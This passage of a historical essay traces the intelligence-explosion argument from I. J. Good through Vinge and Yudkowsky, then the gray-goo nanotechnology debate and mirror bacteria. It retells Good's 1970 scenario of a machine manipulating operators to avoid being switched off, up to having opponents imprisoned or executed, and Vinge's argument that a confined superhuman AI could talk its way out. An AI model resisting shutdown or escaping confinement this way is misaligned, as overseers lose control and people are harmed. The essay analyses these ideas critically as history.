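4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the work does not get harder faster than the designers improve.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

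The third step follows from the first two, except for a small gap. Good compared the machine with any one person, but it takes an industry to build a computer, and a machine might outthink each engineer in that industry without outperforming all of them working together.

The fourth step is the weakest. In its simplest form, it assumes that designing better machines gets no harder as machines improve. The argument can still work if the task gets harder, as long as the designers' ability grows faster. Good did not state this assumption and wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. He came closest to defending it when he called it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Even if he was right, his estimate covers only the price of the first ultraintelligent machine, not the difficulty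 of designing later ones.

In 1962, however, he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and thought it unlikely. In a footnote, he wondered whether a brain could have too many neurons to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. An editorial note at the end of the chapter added that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. This objection appeared in print three years before the famous version of the argument.

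Good was both worried and hopeful. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value C. F. Carter had estimated at £100,000 million or more. Good called this amount a "megakeynes", although he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Others expected it sooner. According to the journalist Darrach (1970), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years, and that it would then educate itself to genius level in a few months.

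Good's condition about docility is hard to satisfy because people would already have to trust the machine before taking its advice on how to control it. In a 1970 passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he explained how such advice could go wrong. Some people had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend that they be paid well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

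In Good's account, the machine gains power by giving advice that people choose to follow, a step missing from Turing's prediction. Good also went further than Wiener, whose operators did not know when to switch the machine off, by describing operators who no longer want to. He concluded that people must watch a machine's "motivation", as they should a politician's, and proposed an association to study the problem. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

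### Reasons to build it anyway

In 1966, the writer Cade argued that people would build a superhuman machine despite the danger. A government could limit the information the machine received, but this would make its advice worse. If the government gave the machine everything it needed, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Yet a country led by such a machine would come to dominate the others, so sooner or later somebody would build one, and other nations would have to choose between handing control to machines and being ruled by nations that already had.

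The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a different reason in *Mind Children* (1988). He accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought people had very little choice but to build them if their culture was to remain viable. A deadly virus, an asteroid or the swelling sun would eventually threaten it, he argued, and a bigger, more capable culture would be better able to cope. If it grew fast enough, it might survive for ever. But Moravec was promising survival to the culture, not to the people in it. Someone who thinks humans matter for their own sake can therefore accept his account of these dangers and still reject his conclusion.

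### Vinge's near-certainty

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught at San Diego State University, raised the subject in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 and compared the coming change to a black hole, according to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*. He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

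Vinge listed four ways in which it might arrive. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become superhuman through close connections with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the variety as a further reason for confidence. His case for expecting a singularity, however, combines three separate arguments:

- **Acceleration.** Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and at that rate it would soon match the brain. Vinge took the trend from Moravec, and based his dates largely on it.
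- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds greater than ours would make progress faster, and would create still greater minds in less time. Here he quoted Good at length.
- **Competition.** Every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Claims about acceleration, about whether minds get easier to improve, and about how governments will behave each depend on different evidence. Chip makers' records are evidence about acceleration, but they cannot establish that minds get easier to improve, and we cannot predict what governments will do from either of the first two claims. Vinge nevertheless concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He also described the intelligence explosion as an "exponential runaway", although exponential growth has no singularity.

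Vinge's argument about competition resembles Cade's and has the same form as von Neumann's 1955 case against prohibition. Vinge's reference list includes neither work, so he may have arrived at the argument independently. He did draw on von Neumann's authority, quoting Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation between the two men and commenting that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam had left it unclear whether von Neumann used the word himself. Vinge also pointed out that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

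Vinge changed the tone of Good's argument more than its logic. He kept Good's condition that the machine be docile, but left out the opening claim that human survival depended on the machine. He also complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, since an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is unfair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959 and described a takeover in 1970. The comparison is also weak, because rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want. Good saw control as a condition people might meet, while Vinge treated its loss as the normal result and called the physical extinction of humanity one possibility, perhaps not even the scariest.

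Vinge also argued, in reply to Eric Drexler, that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. Drexler had proposed restricting such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. In one of the jailers' days, the prisoner would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that would also lead to escape. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

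The thought experiment depends on a prisoner who wants to leave and jailers who act on what it tells them. A machine that could only submit mathematical proofs to an automatic checker would have far fewer ways to escape. Vinge could reply that such a machine is less useful, so somebody would build a freer one. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from competition. If governments or companies could agree to confine their machines, the prisoner's speed alone would not show that every form of confinement must fail.

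Vinge was less certain in other parts of the essay. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Computers might then stop improving because people could not automate the design of anything so complicated. Vinge also hoped that connecting people more closely with computers would prove safer than building separate minds, but he was sure only that it might offer more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhanced individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge feared that humans would bring with them the deadly competitiveness they had evolved.

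### The sum that comes to four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the explosion arithmetically in his essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's opening lines, which begin with computing speed doubling every two years. The next line changes this to every two years of work, and the one after that to every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are computer programs, faster computers let them fit more subjective years into each calendar year.

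In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the result on the email list of the Extropians, a libertarian group that favoured using technology to overcome human biological limits. Computer power would go to infinity four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence. The machines need two years for the first doubling. They then work twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, then three:

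2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

The sum, S, is finite because halving every term gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is the original series without its first term, 2. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain, so the growth is hyperbolic. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quotes the essay's estimate of human equivalence in around 2035, which would put infinity in about 2039.

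Even the four-year figure holds only if the researchers run at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they speed up continuously as the hardware improves, the total is 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 years.

An infinite series of doublings in speed can fit into a finite time only if the machines do all the work, without waiting for people, factories or experiments. If manufacturing each new generation takes three months, however fast the designers think, twenty doublings take about nine years instead of four, and speed still grows a million-fold. But every later doubling also takes at least three months, so growth settles into an ordinary exponential and never reaches infinity.

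The doublings must also be able to continue without limit. No physical computer can run infinitely fast, so the infinity is a feature of the formula, as it was in Heinz von Foerster's population forecast. But the practical claim requires far less than infinite speed. After ten doublings, which take just under four years, the machines think about a thousand times as fast as when they began.

The remaining assumption is that every doubling takes the same two years of subjective work. The economist Robin Hanson had already raised the difficulty, in the message that Yudkowsky was answering with his sum. Getting smarter might become difficult so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve, Hanson wrote, and nobody knew enough to rule that out. His objection is easy to add to the series. Suppose that each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, while the machines doing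 it are twice as fast. The time needed is then multiplied by r/2 at every step:

| Work per doubling multiplies by | Years for the first four doublings | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no finite total |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | no finite total |

So the work can become harder and still allow an explosion, but only if r stays below 2. At 2, growth is steadily exponential, and above 2 the machines keep improving but at a slowing rate. Yudkowsky claimed that the sum answered the objection, because "recursive Moore's Law" would overcome any task, however its difficulty scaled. If the speed of computers really did go to infinity, they would finish any finite amount of thinking. But designing faster computers might also get harder, so his answer assumed what Hanson had questioned.

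Another member of the list, Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, saying that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for many years afterward, so he was premature if he meant chips in general. His complaint does show that "computer power" is not a single quantity, since a machine that must wait for its memory gains little from a faster processor.

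Yudkowsky soon withdrew much of the argument. In September 1998, he told the list that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument (Yudkowsky, 1998). He conceded that he could not justify doublings that continued forever, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. But he was no less confident. He thought that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years, and he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. He later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in producing more of it, and its last section is titled "An Open Problem".

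### Diminishing returns and the meaning of intelligence

Computer chess offers some evidence about whether improvement gets harder. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy charted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards using Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves the same way, machines would need exponentially growing resources to keep improving at a constant rate.

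The straight line depends on the scale, though. A lead of 100 Elo points means the stronger player is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 316 to 1. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of winning, and chess programs followed it well past the best human players. Those programs did not design their successors, so the chart of what people got from larger inputs cannot show what would happen if the output were used in the research.

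Deciding what counts as improvement is harder outside chess. In a reply to the list, Lorrey (1996) quotes Hanson as also objecting to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness. Vinge had made a similar distinction with his example of a fast-thinking dog. Good avoided defining intelligence by requiring his machine to surpass people at *every* intellectual activity. But his argument also depends on each machine being better than the last, and it is not obvious how to rank two machines when one designs better chips and the other better experiments.

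A defender of Good's argument can reply that the intelligence explosion does not require a general scale, only that each machine be better than the last at designing machines. This makes the premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because a machine that is superb at designing chips may not be able to manipulate its operators as Good described in 1970. A takeover would also require improvement in skills such as persuasion and planning. Good's definition includes those skills from the start, which is one reason his first step is more demanding than it looks.

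Muehlhauser (2012) argued that an intelligence explosion could come about through any of several paths, just as eyes evolved and markets emerged in different ways. People tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are. Vinge had also drawn confidence from a list of paths. Having more paths makes it more likely that somebody will build the first superhuman mind. It does less to make an explosion likely afterwards, because every path depends on the fourth step of Good's argument. If minds become much harder to improve as they get better, that is an obstacle whether the first superhuman mind began as a computer, a network or an enhanced human being.

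Researchers also cannot tell whether improvement will sustain itself just from machines doing a growing share of the research. Suppose that machines take over a quarter of the work of designing their successors and do it instantly, while people take as long as before to do the rest. Each new design then takes three quarters of the time, so progress is a third faster. If the machines do 90 per cent of the work, progress is ten times as fast. These gains are large, but each happens only once unless the machines' share keeps growing or people also get faster. To find out whether improvement sustains itself, researchers would also have to measure how much machine work each new improvement takes, and whether that amount is rising faster than the machines' ability to do it.

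## Why was nanotechnology feared before AI, and what became of that fear?

Nanotechnology became a public controversy before AI did, although the fear of AI was older. I. J. Good had mentioned extermination by machines in 1959, a generation before anyone published a warning about runaway molecular machines. By 2004 a bestselling novelist, a campaign group and the heir to the British throne had all helped to put nanotechnology in the newspapers, while governments still had no policy on superintelligent machines.

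A likely reason nanotechnology was feared first is that people already knew bacteria could copy themselves, and simple arithmetic showed how quickly the copies would multiply. There was no similar example of a machine that kept making itself more intelligent. Eric Drexler made both the comparison with bacteria and the calculation in 1986.

### Machines that place atoms

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that people had always handled atoms in bulk, trillions at a time, whether they were making flint axes or silicon chips. He described a new technology that would handle atoms individually, and called it molecular technology or nanotechnology. Fourmilab notes in a review of one of his later books that a Japanese paper had used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 with an entirely different meaning.

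His evidence that such machines were possible came from biology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows instructions on a strand of RNA, much as 1950s machine tools followed punched tape. Biologists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty molecules, mixed the pieces in a test tube and got working ribosomes back. Programmable molecular machines therefore already existed, and the question was whether engineers could design their own.

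Drexler expected engineers to begin with proteins. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long natural protein would fold, but he argued that this was a scientist's problem, because engineers could choose proteins that fold predictably and ignore the rest. He was right. Researchers now design new proteins by computer, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

The later steps have gone less well. Protein machines were supposed to build tougher machines, leading eventually to the "assembler", a device with a tiny arm that would build an object piece by piece, pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Nobody has made one. Drexler wrote that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist, though critics sometimes attacked him for promising a machine that could make anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points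 out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs only in a section heading of his book.

A single assembler would also be nearly useless. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. Making anything large would require enormous numbers of assemblers, and the cheapest way to get them would be to have assemblers build more assemblers. These replicators made Drexler's proposal both economically attractive and frightening.

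Artificial intelligence had a secondary role in the argument. Drexler expected computer programs to take over engineering design, including the design of assemblers. Assemblers would in turn build better computers, and he thought a machine running on them might think a million times faster than a brain. In his foreword to Drexler's book, Marvin Minsky also imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of microscopic processors. Each technology would therefore speed up the other, so even a reader who doubted that either would arrive soon had to consider what would happen if one did.

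### Accident, misuse and power

Drexler described the dangers in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Three of them are worth separating, because people have often treated an argument about one as though it settled the others.

The best-known fear was of an accident. Drexler imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, crowding out real plants and filling the biosphere with inedible foliage. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything, which might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People who worked on the subject called this the gray goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be gray or gooey, and that the name emphasized that they could outcompete living things without being valuable. He concluded that "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating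 assemblers."

The chapter also covers deliberate misuse. An army could release replicators as it might release germs, but it could program the replicators to attack only chosen targets and to stop at a chosen point. Drexler's weapons would avoid most of the practical objections to biological weapons, which are that they are slow, unreliable and liable to infect the side that uses them.

His remaining concern was the power that would go to whoever developed the technology first, a danger that required neither a laboratory error nor anyone who wanted mass death. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which can destroy a city but can't help run one, replicators and capable AI could help a government control its population. The government could arm itself very quickly, watch everybody and do without its own citizens as workers or soldiers. That would remove one of the main reasons governments have for keeping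 their people alive and reasonably content.

Drexler considered a ban on the research but rejected it for much the same reasons as von Neumann in 1955. Drexler wanted cautious democracies to take the lead and then build "active shields", defensive machines that would patrol the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body. But if the danger is that somebody gains overwhelming power by developing nanotechnology first, advising one's own side to do so reassures only the people on that side.

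### The arithmetic of a bottle

Freitas and Merkle reprint the calculation that made the accident famous. Drexler estimated that a replicator with its own small computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

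One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies also make copies, so after n periods of a thousand seconds there are 2ⁿ replicators. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, and 2³⁶ is more than 68 billion. If the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, each replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the rest follows:

| Doublings | Time | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
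| 36 | 10 hours | just over a milligram |
| 66 | 18 hours | about 1.5 tonnes |
| 106 | 29 hours | more than all the carbon in living things |
| 138 | 38 hours | more than the earth |

The slow start matters as much as the finish. After ten hours, more than a quarter of the time needed to reach the mass of the earth, the whole colony would be a speck that a cleaner might wipe off a bench.

Drexler knew that the last rows could not happen, because his replicator was floating in a bottle of chemicals that, he noted, would run dry long before then. In October 1987 the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) repeated his figures of fifteen minutes and 68 billion but dropped this condition, describing replicators that built copies of themselves out of "air or mud". This changed the argument greatly, because a bottle holds a fixed amount of specially prepared chemicals, while a machine that can use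 mud has the whole planet as raw material. Such a machine would also be far harder to design than the one in Drexler's calculation.

Doubling also assumes that replicators never wear out. Freitas and Merkle call such replicators immortal, and expect real ones to break down after some number of copies or switch to other work. The computer scientist Nick Szabo raised a more basic doubt in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*. He observes that even a bacterium depends on other organisms to make much of what it eats. The simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which grows slowly. Szabo suspected a trade-off between being able to live on anything and being able to reproduce fast. If he is right, the gray goo scenario requires a combination of abilities that no machine can have.

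### What would slow the goo down

The first detailed estimate of these limits was published fourteen years later, in April 2000, the month Bill Joy retold Drexler's warning to a much larger audience. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examined the limits one at a time. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Robert Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and wanted the technology to succeed.

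Freitas began with the worst case, in which nothing slows the replicators. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 23 per cent is carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like machines Drexler had in mind. Freitas thought a minimal replicator might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. At that rate, its descendants would use up the carbon in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. His replicators were ten times as fast as Drexler's, so his reassuring results did not come from assuming slow machines.

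The first obstacle to replicators spreading over the earth is distance, which is good protection against an accident but hardly any against an attack. Drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second, replicators from a single leak would take around a month to spread worldwide. An attacker could release them in many places at once, which would cut the time to six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced sites, or 40 minutes with a million.

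Replicators could also run short of sulphur. Existing designs called for much more than living things contain, and waiting for enough could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer could probably find a recipe that needed less. The energy limit is harder to avoid through design. Diamond stores more energy than the plants and animals it would be made from, so the replicators might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon. That would save very little of the biosphere, since the remaining carbon could end up in the air as carbon dioxide. Oxygen would not run short, because burning the entire biosphere would use up only half a per cent of it.

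Freitas relied most on the limit set by heat. Rearranging molecules releases waste heat, which he assumed would be about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would then need some 20 months to finish. Faster ones would warm it more and be easier to notice. He took 4°C to be near the smallest warming that climatologists could detect immediately, and concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he had examined.

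Early warning helps only if defenders can act on it, and the effective countermeasures that Freitas assumed they would have ready do not exist. His calculation still changes what people should fear. The biosphere would not disappear overnight, and he thought a machine able to eat every sort of living thing would take such long and deliberate work to build that it was highly unlikely to arise by accident.

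The programmer Hal Finney responded to the paper within weeks on the Extropians' email lists. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly consisted of generalities, but said he had several concerns. He was particularly interested in Freitas's "aerovore", a replicator made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which could get everything it needed from the air. Finney thought it questionable whether anyone could build a machine from those four elements, because most large designs needed others. If somebody could, it would reproduce reasonably fast.

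### Rules for engineers and races between states

Drexler had helped to found the Foresight Institute. According to its *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute began when the book appeared, to promote the benefits of the new technologies and prevent careless or malicious misuse. It was unusual for the same people to promote a technology and warn about it, and this shaped their advice, which was always about how to proceed.

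In 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, and the following year it published guidelines for developers. Their central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could satisfy it by making the machines depend on a fuel or component not found in nature, or by having an outside computer broadcast the instructions, so that a stray machine would have none to follow. The guidelines also discouraged any design that could evolve, since a replicator that mutates might lose its safeguards. Members took the technical questions seriously, and the institute's *Thinking about nanotech accidents* asked people coming to its next gathering to read or at least skim Freitas first.

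These rules are sensible for a careful engineer, but they were voluntary, and they do nothing to stop engineers who ignore them or a government that wants a weapon.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, thought governments were the main problem. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a Foresight conference, he began with the stalemate produced by nuclear weapons, in which each side knows roughly what the other has and neither can strike without being destroyed in return. He argued that self-replicating factories would end this stalemate. If countries could multiply their arsenals in weeks, the first to begin might gain a decisive lead, so each would have a reason to begin before its rival. The weapons would be new, secret and untested, and some would exist only as designs not yet built, so nobody could be confident of surviving an attack and hitting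 back. Warning times would also shrink, and two countries that both preferred peace might go to war because each thought it too dangerous to wait.

Gubrud called for a single international security system, close to what the United States had proposed for atomic energy in 1946 and failed to get. This was the opposite of Drexler's advice to keep the democracies ahead.

Gubrud's argument has lasted better than gray goo because it requires only a fully automated arms industry. He named "artificial general intelligence" as another way to get one, which was among the first uses of the phrase. But he could not show that states would behave as he described. HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009), from a Dutch security think tank, reviewed 59 foresight studies and found that nanotechnology might make large stocks of conventional weapons obsolete, but that it was unclear whether an arms race would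 follow. Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, an essay that opens with a quotation from Joy, called the fear of new weapons justified and asked the existing arms-control bodies to start work on the problem.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

All of these arguments hold only if somebody can build an assembler. Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that nobody would ever build one.

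Smalley saw two fundamental problems with assemblers. A chemical reaction involves the two atoms that are going to bond and a dozen or so others nearby, and an assembler would need a separate arm to control each of them. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre wide. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to an arm firmly enough to be carried will often not come off in the right place.

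Drexler and several colleagues replied the same year that Smalley was criticizing a machine nobody had proposed. They said an assembler would hold one reactive molecule in a suitable position and let ordinary chemistry do the rest, as an enzyme does, so it would not need to grip every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes reliably build complicated molecules without the fingers that Smalley had called too fat and too sticky.

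Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, in four letters that Drexler later reprinted as an appendix to a new edition of his book. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but objected that enzymes work in water, where chemistry can make wood, flesh and bone but not steel or silicon chips. He argued that Drexler's machines would have the limitations of living things if they used enzymes, and that otherwise Drexler had to say what chemistry they would use. Drexler answered that the machines would work without a solvent, moving molecules along conveyors and pressing them together mechanically, and that he had published the physics. Smalley thought this was pretending. He said that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as you want, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love.

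Drexler and Smalley each correctly identified the weakest point in the other's argument. Smalley never showed that controlling one molecule requires an arm for every neighbouring atom, and cells are good evidence that it does not. But Drexler cited cells as support for a kind of chemistry that cells do not do. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and reached a weaker conclusion than either man had, that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing might become.

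Smalley's last letter suggests that the dispute was not entirely about chemistry. He had asked schoolchildren for essays on nanotechnology, and about half of them assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Many were worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Smalley had also urged Congress to fund research on nanoscale materials, and the researchers did not want the public to think they were building gray goo. This gave him a motive to argue that such robots were impossible, but it doesn't make his argument wrong, and Drexler had an equally strong motive to argue that they were possible.

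### A novel, a campaign and a prince

The children could have got the idea from many places. In November 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller in which a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny flying machines that reproduce, learn and hunt people. Drexler's artificial bacteria would have destroyed the world without hunting anyone, but a novelist needs an enemy that can chase people. The change is a fair example of what Nick Bostrom had just called good-story bias.

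The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, asked for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its January 2003 report, *The Big Down*, mentioned gray goo, but its main complaints were that nobody had tested the particles already on sale and that a few large companies would own the technology. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of gray goo after reading the group's work. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He worried instead that new materials might have unexpected effects, as the drug thalidomide had.

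The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report discussed gray goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. The main text was about nanoparticles and nanotubes, which factories were already making. Particles that small can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance, so the academies recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals and that factories avoid releasing them.

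By then the word "nanotechnology" had changed its meaning. Drexler had used it for machines that place atoms, but most scientists and the programmes that funded them used it for very small particles, coatings and tubes. The academies therefore responded to the public's fear by addressing the regulation of products such as sunscreen. This work was useful, but it did not address Drexler's concern about power. Newspapers and scientists had discussed the accident, but hardly anyone had asked what a government might do with a factory that could build factories.

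### Factories that cannot escape

Drexler stopped treating accidental runaway replication as a central concern. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. The Foresight Institute's announcement of the paper, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), describes the fear of gray goo as "overactive". Drexler told *Nature* that month that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

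Phoenix and Drexler proposed replacing organism-like replicators with a factory that might fit on a desk, with rows of molecular arms bolted in place. People supply it with purified chemicals and instructions. Some arms join molecules into small parts, and others join those into larger parts until the product is finished. One factory can make the parts for another, so production can still grow exponentially when its owners want it to. But the factory cannot move, live on grass or mud, or mutate, so it is no more likely to run out of control than a photocopier. As an example of a product, the Foresight Institute describes a laptop with a billion processors. It also mentions an animated film of the process that Drexler made with John Burch in 2005.

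The paper shows that nobody needs free-living replicators, which removes the reason for building them and makes a ban reasonable, but it does not show that they are impossible to build. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might build one deliberately, with great difficulty and little to gain. They worried more about the factories themselves, which could produce weapons in great quantity, and they recommended treating the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control. This brought Drexler close to Gubrud's position. It also matched Bostrom's 2002 ranking of these risks, which put misuse ahead of accident.

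By 2013, when he published *Radical Abundance*, Drexler preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing". He then moved to Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his research concentrated on the risks of AI. Molecular machines also became part of other people's arguments about AI. In the 1986 argument, AI was a tool that would help engineers develop nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI, instead presents nanotechnology as one of the things that a machine smarter than people might develop. It uses living cells, as Drexler did, to show how much is physically possible, but it no longer includes the human engineers or the guidelines they were supposed to follow.

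### Mirror bacteria

The recent concern most similar to gray goo comes from biology. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins only from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA only from "right-handed" sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building bacteria in which all these molecules are reversed. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the warning.

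They reasoned from the fact that organisms recognise one another by shape. Immune systems detect bacteria partly by breaking up their proteins and recognising the pieces, and the enzymes that do this would work poorly on mirror proteins. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror bacteria, and most microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting them. A mirror bacterium would also have trouble finding food, since it could not use much of what other organisms produce, but it could use some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. It might grow slowly and still spread, because little would kill it. The scientists thought it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove it from the environment once it was established.

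In most respects, this is the accident Drexler described, with a replicator that natural enemies cannot stop and an outcome that nobody can undo. The food problem is also the one that Freitas and Szabo raised. Nothing suggests that the authors took the argument from Drexler, though some of them must have heard of gray goo. They built their case from immunology and ecology, and anyone who asks what would happen if a new microbe had no predators is likely to reach a similar conclusion. Drexler also used bacteria as his model, so the resemblance may come more from that shared model than from his influence.

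The warning about mirror cells is stronger than his in one way, because making them would not require a new kind of chemistry. Mirror molecules obey the same laws as ordinary ones, and chemists have already made mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy genetic material. The warning also came from people with something to lose, since several of its authors had wanted to make mirror cells. They thought this was at least a decade away, and they asked laboratories not to attempt it and funders not to support it.

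They did not ask for an end to mirror chemistry, which may produce useful drugs because the body is slow to break mirror molecules down. Phoenix and Drexler had made a similar distinction, accepting molecular factories but opposing self-replicating machines. It is harder to decide how much of the work leading up to a mirror organism should be allowed. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed whether restrictions should begin before the creation of a complete mirror cell, for example at a mirror ribosome. A working mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, and it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to build.

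## What did mailing lists and web essays add?

Mailing lists let people answer an argument within hours. After Eric Drexler described gray goo in 1986, fourteen years passed before anyone published a detailed estimate of what would slow it down. But when the programmer Hal Finney defended Vernor Vinge's ideas on the Extropians' email list on 7 September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson replied within about three hours. Much of what the lists added was criticism like Hanson's. They also put future authors in touch with one another, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so ideas that reached print in the 2000s may have begun as emails years earlier.

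### From a magazine to a moderated list

According to Krieger, Forste and colleagues in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the Extropians took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. More used the word as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth, vitality and intelligence. Extropy Institute's 47-page *Extropy n.2* (1993) included "Pigs in cyberspace" by the roboticist Hans Moravec, as well as articles by Finney on electronic cash and J. Storrs Hall on computers built from molecular parts. The magazine later moved to the web as *Extropy Online*.

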